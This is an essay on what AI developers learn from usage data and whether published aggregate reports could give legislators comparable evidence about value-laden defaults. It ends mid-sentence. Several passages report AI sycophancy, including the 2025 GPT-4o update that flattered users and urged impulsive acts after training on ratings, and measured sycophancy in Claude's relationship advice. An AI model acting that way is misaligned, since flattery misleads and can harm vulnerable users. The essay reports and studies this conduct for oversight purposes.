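# What AI developers learn from real usage, and whether aggregate reports can give outsiders comparable evidence

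## What developers can see of their models' use

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep records of many of the conversations people have with their assistants. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that in July 2025, 700 million users were sending OpenAI's ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Some of those messages raise matters on which people disagree about what a good answer is, and the developer has had to decide, in training or in written rules, how its model handles them. Legislators, regulators, citizens' panels and researchers may want to make those decisions themselves, or at least judge them, but they mostly lack the records. Developers might remedy this by publishing statistics about use that expose nobody's conversations. How much outsiders could learn from such statistics depends first on what the developers themselves can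 see.

OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that ChatGPT should not answer the question "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" It should instead ask questions and help the user weigh the pros and cons. Reasonable people could object to this rule. A close friend would often just answer, and a counsellor who works with abused women might think a balanced list of pros and cons is the wrong reply to some of the people who ask.

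A legislator with such doubts can open an account and ask the model the question two hundred times in different wordings. She will learn how it handles her own test questions, but not how many people ask the question in earnest, what they have told the model beforehand, or whether they argue with its replies.

A developer can learn a good deal about how people use its model. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. It then used a language model as a classifier, to sort the conversations into categories. In about 38,000 of them, or 6 percent, people wanted to know what they should do in their own lives, and 12 percent of those conversations concerned relationships. Another classifier looked for sycophancy, meaning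 excessive agreement or praise, and flagged 9 percent of all the guidance conversations but 25 percent of the ones about relationships. Users pushed back against Claude in 21 percent of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15 percent in other domains. Claude was sycophantic in 18 percent of conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9 percent where they didn't. Anthropic used these patterns to create synthetic training conversations for its next models.

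Nobody outside Anthropic could have produced those figures. The post doesn't report how often Claude told somebody to leave, which might be the number our legislator wants most, although the company could presumably calculate it with the same tools.

A *value-laden default* is what a model does on a contested matter when neither the user nor the business deploying the model has instructed otherwise. Such instructions can change much of a model's behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rulebook for its models, separates fixed rules from defaults that users or developers can override, so a user who asks ChatGPT for a blunt verdict on her boyfriend may no longer be getting the default. *Usage data* means records of real conversations with a deployed model, along with related signals such as ratings and account histories. An *outside value-setter* is a person or body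 outside the developer that sets a model's defaults, or has a claim to set or judge them. Legislatures and regulators are clear examples. The roughly one thousand people OpenAI surveyed for *Collective alignment* (2025), whose disagreements led it to change some of its rules, are a weaker one. An *aggregate report* gives counts, shares or group descriptions for many conversations without showing any single conversation. The percentages in Anthropic's post are a small example.

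### The argument about information

An argument for leaving defaults to developers is roughly that someone has to choose them, and only developers have the facts needed to choose well. When a user asks an assistant about leaving a partner, answering takes a side, and declining or listing considerations is also a decision about how far to steer people. Choosing well depends on facts about the people who will meet the default, such as how many there are, what they need and how they take the reply.

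Someone could accept that developers know most about a choice of default and still deny that this entitles them to make it. OpenAI itself says that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. The subject here is the separate claim that developers know what a sound choice of default requires and that outsiders cannot. That claim could be wrong because developers know less than supposed, or because outsiders can learn enough.

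The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers have critical information about their systems that policymakers lack, such as training data, safety problems that came up in development, and the results of internal evaluations. In *Grounding AI Policy*, Nicholas (2024) made the same complaint about usage and called the problem the "use case information gap". He explained that much of what people do on social media is public, whereas people talk to a chatbot one to one, and only the company sees the exchange.

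Nicholas's best example is itself a value-laden default. In 2024, after researchers had found chatbots giving wrong polling places and citing incorrect election laws, Google stopped its assistant Gemini from answering any questions about elections. This may have spared voters misinformation, or it may have made it harder for them to learn about politics. Nicholas points out that nobody can tell which without knowing how many people use Gemini for election information and how they use it, and legislators had no such data.

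Anthropic and OpenAI have both published studies of how their models are used, though on questions they chose themselves, so Nicholas's August 2024 statement that AI companies offered no information about use is out of date. Independent researchers still work mostly with substitutes for company data. The best public collection of real chats is probably WildChat, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), which draws on it. WildChat's first release covers chats from April 2023 to May 2024 on two free chatbots hosted by the Allen Institute for AI, and heavy users dominate it.

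Developers use what they see when they set defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as a public framework for how models should behave, and OpenAI says it changes individual elements as it learns from real-world deployment and feedback. Outsiders can read a revised rule but cannot see the experience that prompted the revision.

### Five questions

What would someone have to know in order to judge a default? At least the answers to these questions:

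1. How often does the situation arise?
2. What does the model do in it?
3. How do users react?
4. What happens to them afterwards?
5. What would have happened under a different default?

They serve from here on as the yardstick for any source of evidence, whoever holds it.

For cases like the user with the doubtful partner, published figures give a rough first indication of frequency. Anthropic's percentages imply that relationship guidance made up about 0.7 percent of the conversations it examined. Chatterji and colleagues put 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages under "Relationships and Personal Reflection". One figure counts conversations and the other messages, and the categories differ, so comparing them reveals little about how the two sets of users differ. ChatGPT's consumer plans carried about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 1.9 percent of that is around 50 million a day.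 The public doesn't know how many of those came from people thinking of leaving a partner.

Anthropic's figures for sycophancy and pushback partly show how the model behaves and how users react. They don't show what happened to people afterwards or what would have happened otherwise. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot measure from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom users would have asked instead. Knowing whom they would have asked would help compare using Claude with not consulting it at all. Someone choosing between defaults needs a narrower comparison, between Claude's current answer and a different one given to the same people asking the same question.

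### The developer's sources

A developer's first source is its logs, which hold what users wrote and what the model replied. Nicholas lists metadata that can accompany this text: timestamps, model version, refusals, usage policy violations, and whether the user regenerated or flagged a response. By sorting the text with a classifier, a developer can count how often each kind of situation occurs, see what the model did in each, and find the reactions that users put into words.

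Ratings give developers more limited information. On Claude's website, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down also shares the conversation with Anthropic, whose staff may then read it with the user's permission. Anthropic receives this feedback only from users who choose to give it. Ratings also depend on what users like, and OpenAI concedes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

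Account histories let a developer follow a person over time. The growth data that Chatterji and colleagues used record how many messages each user sent each day, along with the date the user first tried ChatGPT, the account's country, the subscription plan and a self-reported age band. For a subset of users, the team also related the kinds of message people sent to broad categories of employment and education built from public data. In principle, a developer could use such histories to see whether people who received a particular kind of answer came back. OpenAI says it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes returning as a sign that the product is useful. That seems a weak measure of good advice for someone deciding whether to end a relationship, who might return every night because the advice helped or because nothing got resolved.

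In a *randomised comparison*, or A/B test, a developer randomly assigns users to different versions of a model, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the version. This gives the most direct evidence of what would have happened under a different default, but outsiders cannot run such a test on a developer's users without the developer's cooperation. OpenAI runs these tests on a small number of users before a release and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side answers, and their patterns of use.

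In April 2025, an A/B test misled OpenAI about an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. Users in the test seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI relied on the test results and released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew something was wrong. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

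The speed of that correction supports the argument about information. OpenAI was monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and could act on them within a weekend, though it does not say how much of the warning came from its own records and how much from complaints that anyone could have read. The test counts against the argument, because it measured whether people approved of the model, and they approved of one that OpenAI soon came to regard as a safety concern. A default on break-ups could fail in the same way if the version that tells users what they hope to hear also gets the best ratings.

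Anthropic also has a way of comparing versions that takes fewer resources. It has a newer model continue real conversations in which an older Claude was sycophantic, treating the earlier replies as its own. The conversations come from those that users had submitted as feedback. Opus 4.7 showed about half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. Anthropic does not claim that its new training data caused the drop, because much else changes between models. The method shows what a different model would have written at that point in the chat, but not how the user would have responded.

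People at the companies also read some chats. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic all allow this for safety investigations, troubleshooting or improving their models, according to Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats*. Google may keep reviewed Gemini conversations for up to three years, even if the user deletes them, and Microsoft's users cannot completely opt out of review. Human readers can notice irony, fear or an odd omission that a classifier would miss, but they can read only a tiny share of the chats.

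Safety work combines several of these sources. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for summarising conversations in bulk. It explains that the company discards small groups of users when it studies general patterns but keeps them when it looks for abuse. Results from those safety runs can be traced to individual accounts, and a small number of authorised staff may see them. The company can therefore see usage in much more detail than it publishes.

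### Where the developer cannot see

Some customers pay for a zero-retention agreement, under which the developer agrees not to keep their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues exclude these customers from their analysis. They also leave other business customers out of their published results, although Anthropic does run safety checks on part of its API traffic. These exclusions matter for defaults because a counselling service or an employer may build its own assistant on the same model, and people will ask that assistant the same question.

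Other gaps in the published studies are a matter of choice. Chatterji and colleagues excluded from their samples of classified messages users who had opted out of model training, users who gave an age under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations and banned accounts. OpenAI may hold some of that material, but a legislator worried about teenagers under 18 asking a chatbot for relationship advice cannot learn from the published figures how often they do.

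Developers may have no better view than outsiders of how downloadable models are used. When a company releases a model's files for anyone to run, as Meta did with Llama, there may be no central body that can monitor use, as Nicholas notes. The files include the company's defaults, but users' conversations need not be sent back to it. Companies also can't see how people use their rivals' models. Tamkin and colleagues warn that patterns on Claude may not hold for other assistants, whose users and abilities differ. A rule for the whole industry would therefore need evidence that no single developer has.

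Chat logs also don't show developers why someone wrote a message or what they did afterwards. In Nicholas's example, a request for an email chasing an unpaid bill could come from a fraudster or from someone dreading an awkward conversation. The woman who asked about her boyfriend may leave him, stay and regret it, or have made up her mind before she opened the app, and the developer won't know unless she comes back to report it. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they have taken guidance from Claude. A university could do that too, but it would have a harder time finding them.

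## The case that developers' evidence cannot be matched

Outsiders know no more than developers about what users do after closing the app, and they don't have the logs. OpenAI researchers Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the most informative evidence about how leading models behave rests on data that usually only the models' makers hold. Someone who thinks outsiders can't match this evidence will say that published statistics wouldn't help much, because a developer's real advantage is what it can do after seeing one.

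Suppose Anthropic published a quarterly table about conversations in which people consider leaving a partner, and the share in which users argue with Claude's reply fell by a third this quarter. A legislator reading the table would have no way to find out whether the same people had stopped arguing, the classifier had started to miss arguments, or a change to the model was responsible. An employee with the right access could compare the histories of people who used Claude in both quarters, read some of the conversations, and give the older version of the model to a random share of users. If the results were alarming, the company could change the default within days.

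This view depends only on the claims that judging a default takes several rounds of questions and that every round after the first requires going back to the records. Developers need not be wise or well-meaning for it to hold. A more detailed table would tell the legislator more at the outset, but without the records she still couldn't investigate further.

### Following the same people

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) show what linked histories can add. They drew two samples of conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. One had about a thousand random conversations from each day, the sort of material that goes into an ordinary aggregate report. The other had every conversation that 11,905 users held in those six months, about 813,000 in all, linked through account logins and cookies. They left out anyone who had used the chatbot in the previous three months,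 so most of the histories probably begin near the user's first conversation.

In the daily samples, use changed quickly. Simple factual lookups fell from 62.4 to 49.2 percent of conversations, and requests to write something rose from 6.1 to 11.6 percent. By the end, users were also sending about 1.5 times as many messages per conversation. These changes could mean that people were learning to do more with the chatbot.

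The histories mostly contradict this. Individual users' messages became only 6 to 10 percent more complex, about a third of the change in the whole population. Users active on 11 to 25 days sent fewer messages per conversation over time, even though the population average was rising. The population changed mainly because new people arrived with different habits. To check this, Hicke and Tomlinson took people who were active for only a few days and grouped them by when they joined. The later groups did behave differently from the earlier ones.

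The table on break-ups would have the same problem. The quarterly share could fall because people who once argued with Claude have given up, in which case the model may be wearing them down. It could also fall because newcomers argue less, which would be little evidence about the model. A legislator might want to act only in the first case, but couldn't tell the two apart from the share alone.

The study is limited evidence for the view because Hicke and Tomlinson measured broad features of use and didn't examine any value-laden default. Their measure of whether the user's task got done was also weak. In a validation sample, two human annotators agreed with each other on 62 percent of conversations, and the classifier agreed with one on 52 percent and the other on 39 percent. Hicke and Tomlinson estimate that agreement would be 72 and 81 percent on a typical mix of conversations, but they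 still treat the measure with caution. The finding about new users doesn't depend on this measure, since it also appears in simpler ones such as message counts.

A more serious difficulty for the view is that Hicke and Tomlinson published all of this as averages over groups of more than 200 users, so the public can read what happened to individual users over time without seeing anyone's history. Outsiders still depended on someone with the records to think of following people and to be willing to publish the results, but that is a weaker dependence on the developer than the view claims.

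### Opening the conversations

Clio, which groups similar conversations and describes each group, is designed to show Anthropic more than it shows the public. In research runs, Anthropic discards any group below an *aggregation threshold*, the minimum number of users or conversations a group must contain before anything about it is released. A model then removes any group whose description contains private information. Anthropic skips both steps in safety runs, according to Tamkin and colleagues, and its staff can trace the results of those runs to accounts.

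In one case, Clio found a large group of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, decided that somebody was coordinating them, and removed them. A published table might have included a line for search-engine keywords, but it would have given readers no reason to worry. Before the 2024 US elections, staff also followed up on suspicious groups of conversations by running Clio again, reading a limited number of conversations, and in some cases removing accounts.

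Anthropic has also used Clio to check the classifiers that detect and block harmful conversations. This matters for defaults because a classifier that is too sensitive can hinder people who have done nothing wrong. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation in a random sample a concern score from 1 to 5. They compared each group's average score with how often the safety classifiers had flagged its conversations. The correlation across groups was 0.71, where 1 would mean the two measures rose and fell together perfectly.

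The disagreements were more useful than the correlation. The classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a résumé, perhaps because the personal details made the request look like an attempt to track somebody. They also flagged programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for creatures in the game Dungeons & Dragons. But they often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a group of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

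A correlation of 0.71 is limited evidence that the classifiers work, because it compares two automated judgements, averaged over groups, and a mistake common to both wouldn't lower it. Tamkin and colleagues treat the concern score as correct here because they found it reliable in separate tests. Recognising the false alarms requires less trust in the score, since almost anyone would agree that a paladin's armour rating is harmless. An outsider with only a table of flag rates would have counted the résumé writers among the suspicious users.

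Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio's results are preliminary and need further validation before anyone bases a decision on them. This supports the case for privileged evidence, because if Anthropic's own staff should check a group description before relying on it, a regulator who has only the description is in a poor position to rely on it.

### Trying a new model on old conversations

Developers can also use their records to predict how an unreleased model will behave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, and has an unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations, after removing identifying details, and tracked 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour. Before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, it recorded its predictions so it could check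 them afterwards. Across several releases, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so OpenAI might have predicted 15 occurrences in 100,000 for a behaviour that actually occurred 10 times. Some errors were roughly ten times larger.

Outsiders can copy part of this method. When OpenAI used the public WildChat conversations in place of its own recent ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That may be accurate enough for a legislator who only wants to know whether a behaviour is common or rare. Sheahan and Carroll found a much bigger gap for misbehaviour involving tool use or long tasks, where errors were about 37 times larger than in other categories. WildChat contains little such use.

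These results suggest that outsiders can get fairly close to the developer's evidence on what a model does in ordinary chat, but finding this out required OpenAI's private data. Without that comparison, a university using WildChat could not have known whether its estimates were wrong by a factor of two or of fifty. The method also stops at the model's reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have reacted or what happened next.

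Outside tests can go out of date without the tester knowing. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots over long conversations, reports that one connection to a model behaved in the opposite way when tested again two months later. OpenAI knows when and how it changes a model, but an auditor often has to guess.

### The GPT-4o update

Developers' privileged evidence does not guarantee sound defaults. In April 2025, OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o even though it had logs, ratings, a live A/B test and expert testers. The public knows what went wrong inside the company mainly from OpenAI's two accounts and later reporting. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good report on a system outage.

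The problem began during reinforcement learning, a part of training in which a model writes answers, receives scores for them from several sources, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well. OpenAI added a new source of scores, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT. It combined this with changes to memory and data freshness, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI later thought that the changes together had weakened the main score, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the two accounts, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. OpenAI already had account histories from which it could have learned something about the longer term.

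Three kinds of evidence then reached the people deciding on the release.

1. **Offline evaluations**, in which the model answers prepared questions, generally looked good. None of the evaluations used for release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's own Model Spec told its models to avoid it.
2. **The A/B test** also looked good. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for the New York Times, report that several candidate versions went to some users and that one, known inside the company as HH, stood out. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.
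3. **The expert testers** had doubts, and here the accounts differ. OpenAI says that some of them were more worried about the change in the model's tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and too lavish in its praise. Three employees told them that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

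It's hard to know which account of the testers' warning is right. OpenAI has a reason to make it sound vague, and employees who speak after a failure may remember their warnings as clearer than they were. Either way, people who had talked to the model were uneasy about it, and the measurements showed no problem.

OpenAI followed the measurements, and it has since called this the wrong decision. As context for the company's motives, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by that April, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the team in charge of ChatGPT. A version that brought people back would do well on that measure regardless of what it told them.

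Users complained almost at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI withdrew HH within days, but the version it restored, from late March, seems to have been sycophantic too, though less so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which included the restored one. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's first public account described the restored version as more balanced, which may be true compared with HH, but a reader could easily have concluded that the problem had started only a week earlier and was over.

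An earlier warning had come in March, when Altman and other leaders received strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation. The company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, although it had the conversations that would have shown how widespread the problem was.

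### Indispensable and insufficient

The episode seems to show that developers' private data are indispensable for some questions and insufficient for others. New York Times reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. These cases showed that something needed attention, but not how common such crises were or how many would have happened anyway. After releasing its next main model, GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. No journalist could have produced that estimate, though chat logs may not reveal such conditions reliably.

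Privileged data was much less useful for detecting whether the model had become too flattering. A defender of the view can say that OpenAI was measuring the wrong thing, and some evidence supports this. In early A/B tests of GPT-5, OpenAI measured sycophancy directly and found that it was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75 percent less common for paying users. These are the company's own preliminary figures, but they suggest that the same kind of test could have caught the April problem if it had been set up to measure sycophancy.

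But outsiders didn't need private data to know what to look for. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) that the company hadn't run the right tests. Its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Adler later took the transcript of one ChatGPT user, Allan Brooks, and applied classifiers that OpenAI had built for research with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and made public. Futurism reports that over 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement". One transcript of a conversation that went badly can't show how common such conversations are, but Adler's analysis shows that an outsider could detect this pattern with one user's records and a free tool. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knew, the company wasn't using that tool to look for it.

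More data of the usual kind might not have helped either. OpenAI now uses AI judges to search past conversations for places where the user's mood worsened and to assess whether ChatGPT was to blame. It found that these conversations were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec. This is probably a good way to find replies that annoy or frustrate people, but it seems a poor way to find flattery, because many people enjoy being flattered.

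The speed of the withdrawal also doesn't show much about the quality of OpenAI's evidence. OpenAI could act within days because it controls the servers, and a regulator with the power to order a withdrawal could have relied on users' public complaints. But the regulator would have had no evidence to act on before the release, and would have had trouble working out what had changed afterwards, since OpenAI admits that it didn't proactively announce the update and included too little information in its release notes.

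One failure can't show how often A/B tests mislead developers. Developers rarely publish accounts of tests that stopped a bad update, so the known cases are probably worse than the typical one. OpenAI's response is still informative. It promised to let behaviour problems block a release based on testers' judgement, even when A/B results look good, and to add evaluations for sycophancy. It also promised to improve its A/B tests, but it didn't conclude that it needed more usage data.

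In October 2025, OpenAI was still trying to increase daily use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told employees that month that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, it reported that 0.1 percent of users still chose the model each day. Fortune (2026) reported that some of them were protesting, partly because they found its replacement cold. OpenAI could count these people far more accurately than any outsider, but the count doesn't settle whether their attachment was a reason to keep the model or to withdraw it.

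## The case for published aggregate reports

OpenAI published an estimate of the percentage of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and it didn't have to show anyone a conversation to do so. People who favour public reporting can cite cases like this. Anyone can use such a figure once it is published, even if only the developer can calculate it. If developers regularly published many such figures under stable definitions, legislators and researchers might seldom need the underlying records.

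OpenAI came close to saying so in February 2026, when it launched Signals, a series of public statistics about how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) complains that policymakers lack consistent reference points and that isolated anecdotes can drive public debate. It promises to help decision makers, "from workers to policymakers", make the best decisions possible, and it argues that "credible measurement becomes part of public infrastructure" as AI enters everyday life. It uses the phrase "We share patterns, not people" to summarize its approach to privacy.

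Anthropic argued along similar lines when it published Clio in December 2024. Tamkin and colleagues write that the tool offers insights "difficult or impossible to obtain through other means", and that the public needs this information to develop better governance. They also acknowledge that competitors can learn something about Anthropic's customers from a list of what people do with Claude, and they give this as one reason why companies keep usage data to themselves.

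The decisions OpenAI has in mind are mostly economic, such as what to teach, which workers to train and where to invest. OpenAI's *Research and analysis*, the web page that collects its reports, presents them as evidence about AI's effects on the economy and society. Neither company claims that its reports would let a legislature decide how a model should answer someone who asks about leaving a partner, but that use is a natural extension of what they do claim. A classifier that can count homework questions can presumably count questions about break-ups, and legislators also have to decide with little evidence.

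Whether published reports could help outsiders depends on how developers produce them. Anthropic's Clio derives its categories from the conversations it analyzes, while OpenAI's researchers choose theirs in advance.

### How Clio finds categories

Imagine that Dana, a teacher in a village of a hundred people, tells Claude that her boyfriend Marcus has lost his third job in a year and has started reading her messages. She asks whether she should leave him. Claude lists some things to consider. She replies that she didn't ask for a list and asks what Claude thinks, and Claude says that Marcus reading her messages is a worrying sign.

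Clio starts by answering the same set of questions, called *facets*, about every conversation in a sample. An ordinary program can answer some of them, such as how many turns the conversation had. Clio uses a language model for others. For Dana's conversation, the model might record the language as English and the task as helping the user decide whether to end a relationship.

Clio sorts the conversation by that one sentence, which leaves out Dana's impatience and Claude's eventual answer because the model was asked about the task. Anthropic could have the model describe something else, such as the user's style of prompting, and Clio would then group conversations by that. Anthropic's published account of how people use Claude relies on the question about tasks.

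The next step is to turn each sentence into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map with many dimensions. Sentences with similar meanings get nearby positions. Dana's sentence would lie close to one about a man thinking of divorcing his wife, and far from one about a broken spreadsheet.

Clio then divides the map into groups with a standard method called *k-means clustering*. An analyst chooses the number of groups, k, which can be many thousands for a large sample. The algorithm places k centres on the map and assigns every sentence to the nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average position of its assigned sentences, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the sentences and their centres, so the groups become tighter.

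Tamkin and colleagues found that this works surprisingly well, although conversations form a continuum rather than well-separated groups. The border between conversations about leaving a partner and conversations about repairing a relationship therefore depends partly on k. Several groups may also describe the same behaviour. To count how many people ask Dana's question, someone would have to find all the relevant groups and add them up, and a different k could give a different total. Clio seems better suited to discovering that people have a certain kind of conversation than to counting how often they have it.

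Clio then gives a language model a sample of the sentences from each group and has the model write a title and a short description. Dana's group might be called "Advise on whether to end romantic relationships". Clio next arranges the groups in a hierarchy, using clustering and further prompts. Dana's group might sit under one about family and relationship problems, which might sit under a broad heading such as personal guidance.

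Conversations lose much of their detail as Clio groups them into broader categories. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, a public collection of chats, and traced a few conversations through the levels. One user asked for concepts that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real". Another wanted to reduce the load on a graphics processor while training a language model. At the lowest level, Clio put the first under philosophical questions about reality and the second under technical guidance on language models. Two levels up, both came under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". A legislator could learn almost nothing about a default from the share of conversations in such a broad category.

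Finally, analysts explore the hierarchy as a map or a tree. They can colour the groups by any other facet, such as language or, in an example from Tamkin and colleagues, the fraction of refusals. Anthropic could therefore use Clio to see which subjects Claude most often declines to discuss.

### What happens to the private details

Clio has four layers of privacy protection, and each would affect Dana's conversation at a different point.

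1. **The conversation summary.** The model has instructions to leave private information out of its sentence about the task. Anthropic counts anything that could identify a small group as private, including a village of a hundred people or a business with 15 staff. Dana's village should therefore disappear along with her name and Marcus's.
2. **The aggregation threshold.** The minimum size applies to accounts as well as conversations. If Dana asked the same question in two hundred separate conversations, they would still not form a group that an analyst could see.
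3. **The group description.** The model again has instructions to omit private details, in case some got through in the summaries.
4. **The final audit.** A model reads the finished descriptions and removes any group that still contains private information.

Because Clio produces free text, Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to apply formal guarantees such as differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record can affect what a developer publishes. They rely on tests instead. In an audit of 5,000 Claude conversations, Clio produced no groups that contained private data. This is encouraging, but 5,000 conversations are too few to reveal a leak that happens once in a hundred thousand conversations, and Anthropic has run Clio on a million at a time.

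The protections also limit what a report can contain. The version of Clio that Tamkin and colleagues describe doesn't support analysis by geography, so a legislator couldn't learn what people in her own country ask. She could compare languages, which would help more in Japan, where most Japanese speakers live, than in Ireland, which shares English with many other countries.

### How accurate Clio is

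Anthropic tested the whole process on conversations whose subjects it already knew. Its researchers chose 20 broad topics, such as financial planning and theological questions. Claude divided these into narrower ones and wrote 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio summarised and grouped the conversations without being given the topics, and then assigned each group to one of the 20. It was 94 percent accurate, compared with 5 percent for random guessing, and accuracy stayed above 92 percent in every language.

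Clio was less accurate, at 84 percent, on another 19,488 invented conversations about harmful subjects. Tamkin and colleagues think Claude's evasiveness explains some of the drop, since Claude both wrote and summarised the conversations. Some of the categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices.

This test was fairly easy because Claude wrote each conversation to fit a topic, and Clio had the correct list of topics to choose from at the last step. Real conversations often change subject. People at Anthropic also read 200 real conversations alongside Clio's summaries. Half were a random sample, and safety tools had flagged the other half. The readers judged 96 percent of all the summaries accurate, and 93 percent of those in the random half. Most errors were in long conversations about several subjects, where the summary left out some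 of what the user had asked for. If Dana had spent an hour on lesson plans before she mentioned Marcus, Clio might have filed the conversation under teaching.

The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that about 3 percent of the conversations in each group didn't clearly belong there. Many of these errors were small, such as a request to analyse a stock that ended up among requests to analyse business case studies.

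These results support the claim that Clio can identify what people ask for. They give little evidence of whether it could tell that Claude had taken a side, given in under pressure or politely declined. The closest test was of Claude's concern scores, which ranked the same 200 conversations with a correlation of 0.84 to the human reviewers' ranking. This suggests that a model can make some judgements beyond the topic, though it is easier to recognise that a conversation about making weapons is worrying than that a reply about Marcus is biased.

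Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 at 2024 prices. Extracting the facets cost $45, since a model has to read every conversation, while naming the groups cost $3.75 and building the hierarchy cost six cents. At that rate, Anthropic could ask a new question about a million conversations for under $500. Paying the people who design and check the question would cost far more.

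Anthropic's first published results came from a million conversations on the free and Pro versions of Claude. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10 percent of them, education more than 7 percent, and business strategy and operations nearly 6 percent. Tamkin and colleagues also report smaller groups that probably nobody would have listed in advance, such as dream interpretation, crossword hints, disaster preparedness and counting the r's in "strawberry". Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elderly care.

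A legislator could use such a list to find subjects she hadn't thought of. Dream interpretation, for example, raises a question about defaults, because a model can treat dreams as meaningful or tell the user that they probably aren't. The published results show that people ask Claude about their dreams, but not which of these Claude does.

### How OpenAI counts with fixed categories

Clio's groups can change from one run to the next, which makes trends awkward to follow. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, published in September 2025, Chatterji and colleagues defined their categories first and had language models sort messages into them. They sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and picked one user message at random from each.

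Suppose Dana had gone to ChatGPT and the sample had picked her complaint that she didn't ask for a list. That message would be hard to classify alone, so the classifier also receives up to ten earlier messages from the conversation, each cut off at 5,000 characters. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who writes only "10 more". The earlier request shows that the user means cultural activities to do with teenagers.

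An internal language model called Privacy Filter strips out personal information before any classification. OpenAI's model GPT-5 mini then applies most of the classifiers. They would probably label Dana's message as unrelated to work, "Asking", and "relationships and personal reflection". "Asking" means that the user wants information or advice, "Doing" that they want ChatGPT to produce something, and "Expressing" that they want neither. Another classifier matches messages to 332 work activities from O*NET, a database of occupations supported by the US Department of Labor. The researchers saw only the labels and never read the messages, even after filtering.

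The ten earlier messages include ChatGPT's replies, so the classifier's input would contain the list that annoyed Dana. But none of the published prompts includes an instruction to record whether ChatGPT gave a list, took a side or refused.

Chatterji and colleagues published most of their prompts in full, so outsiders can check what a category such as "relationships and personal reflection", which made up 1.9 percent of messages, contains. The prompt's examples include a man whose wife is angry with him, somebody planning a tenth anniversary and somebody happy about a promotion. A request to write a break-up message would probably count as personal writing instead, since that category's examples include a birthday note for a girlfriend. The 1.9 percent therefore includes many people who aren't considering a break-up and probably leaves out some who have decided on one.

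### How well the classifiers agree with people

To check the classifiers without reading private messages, OpenAI's staff labelled messages from WildChat by hand. The main test used 149 messages. Chatterji and colleagues report agreement as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by luck:

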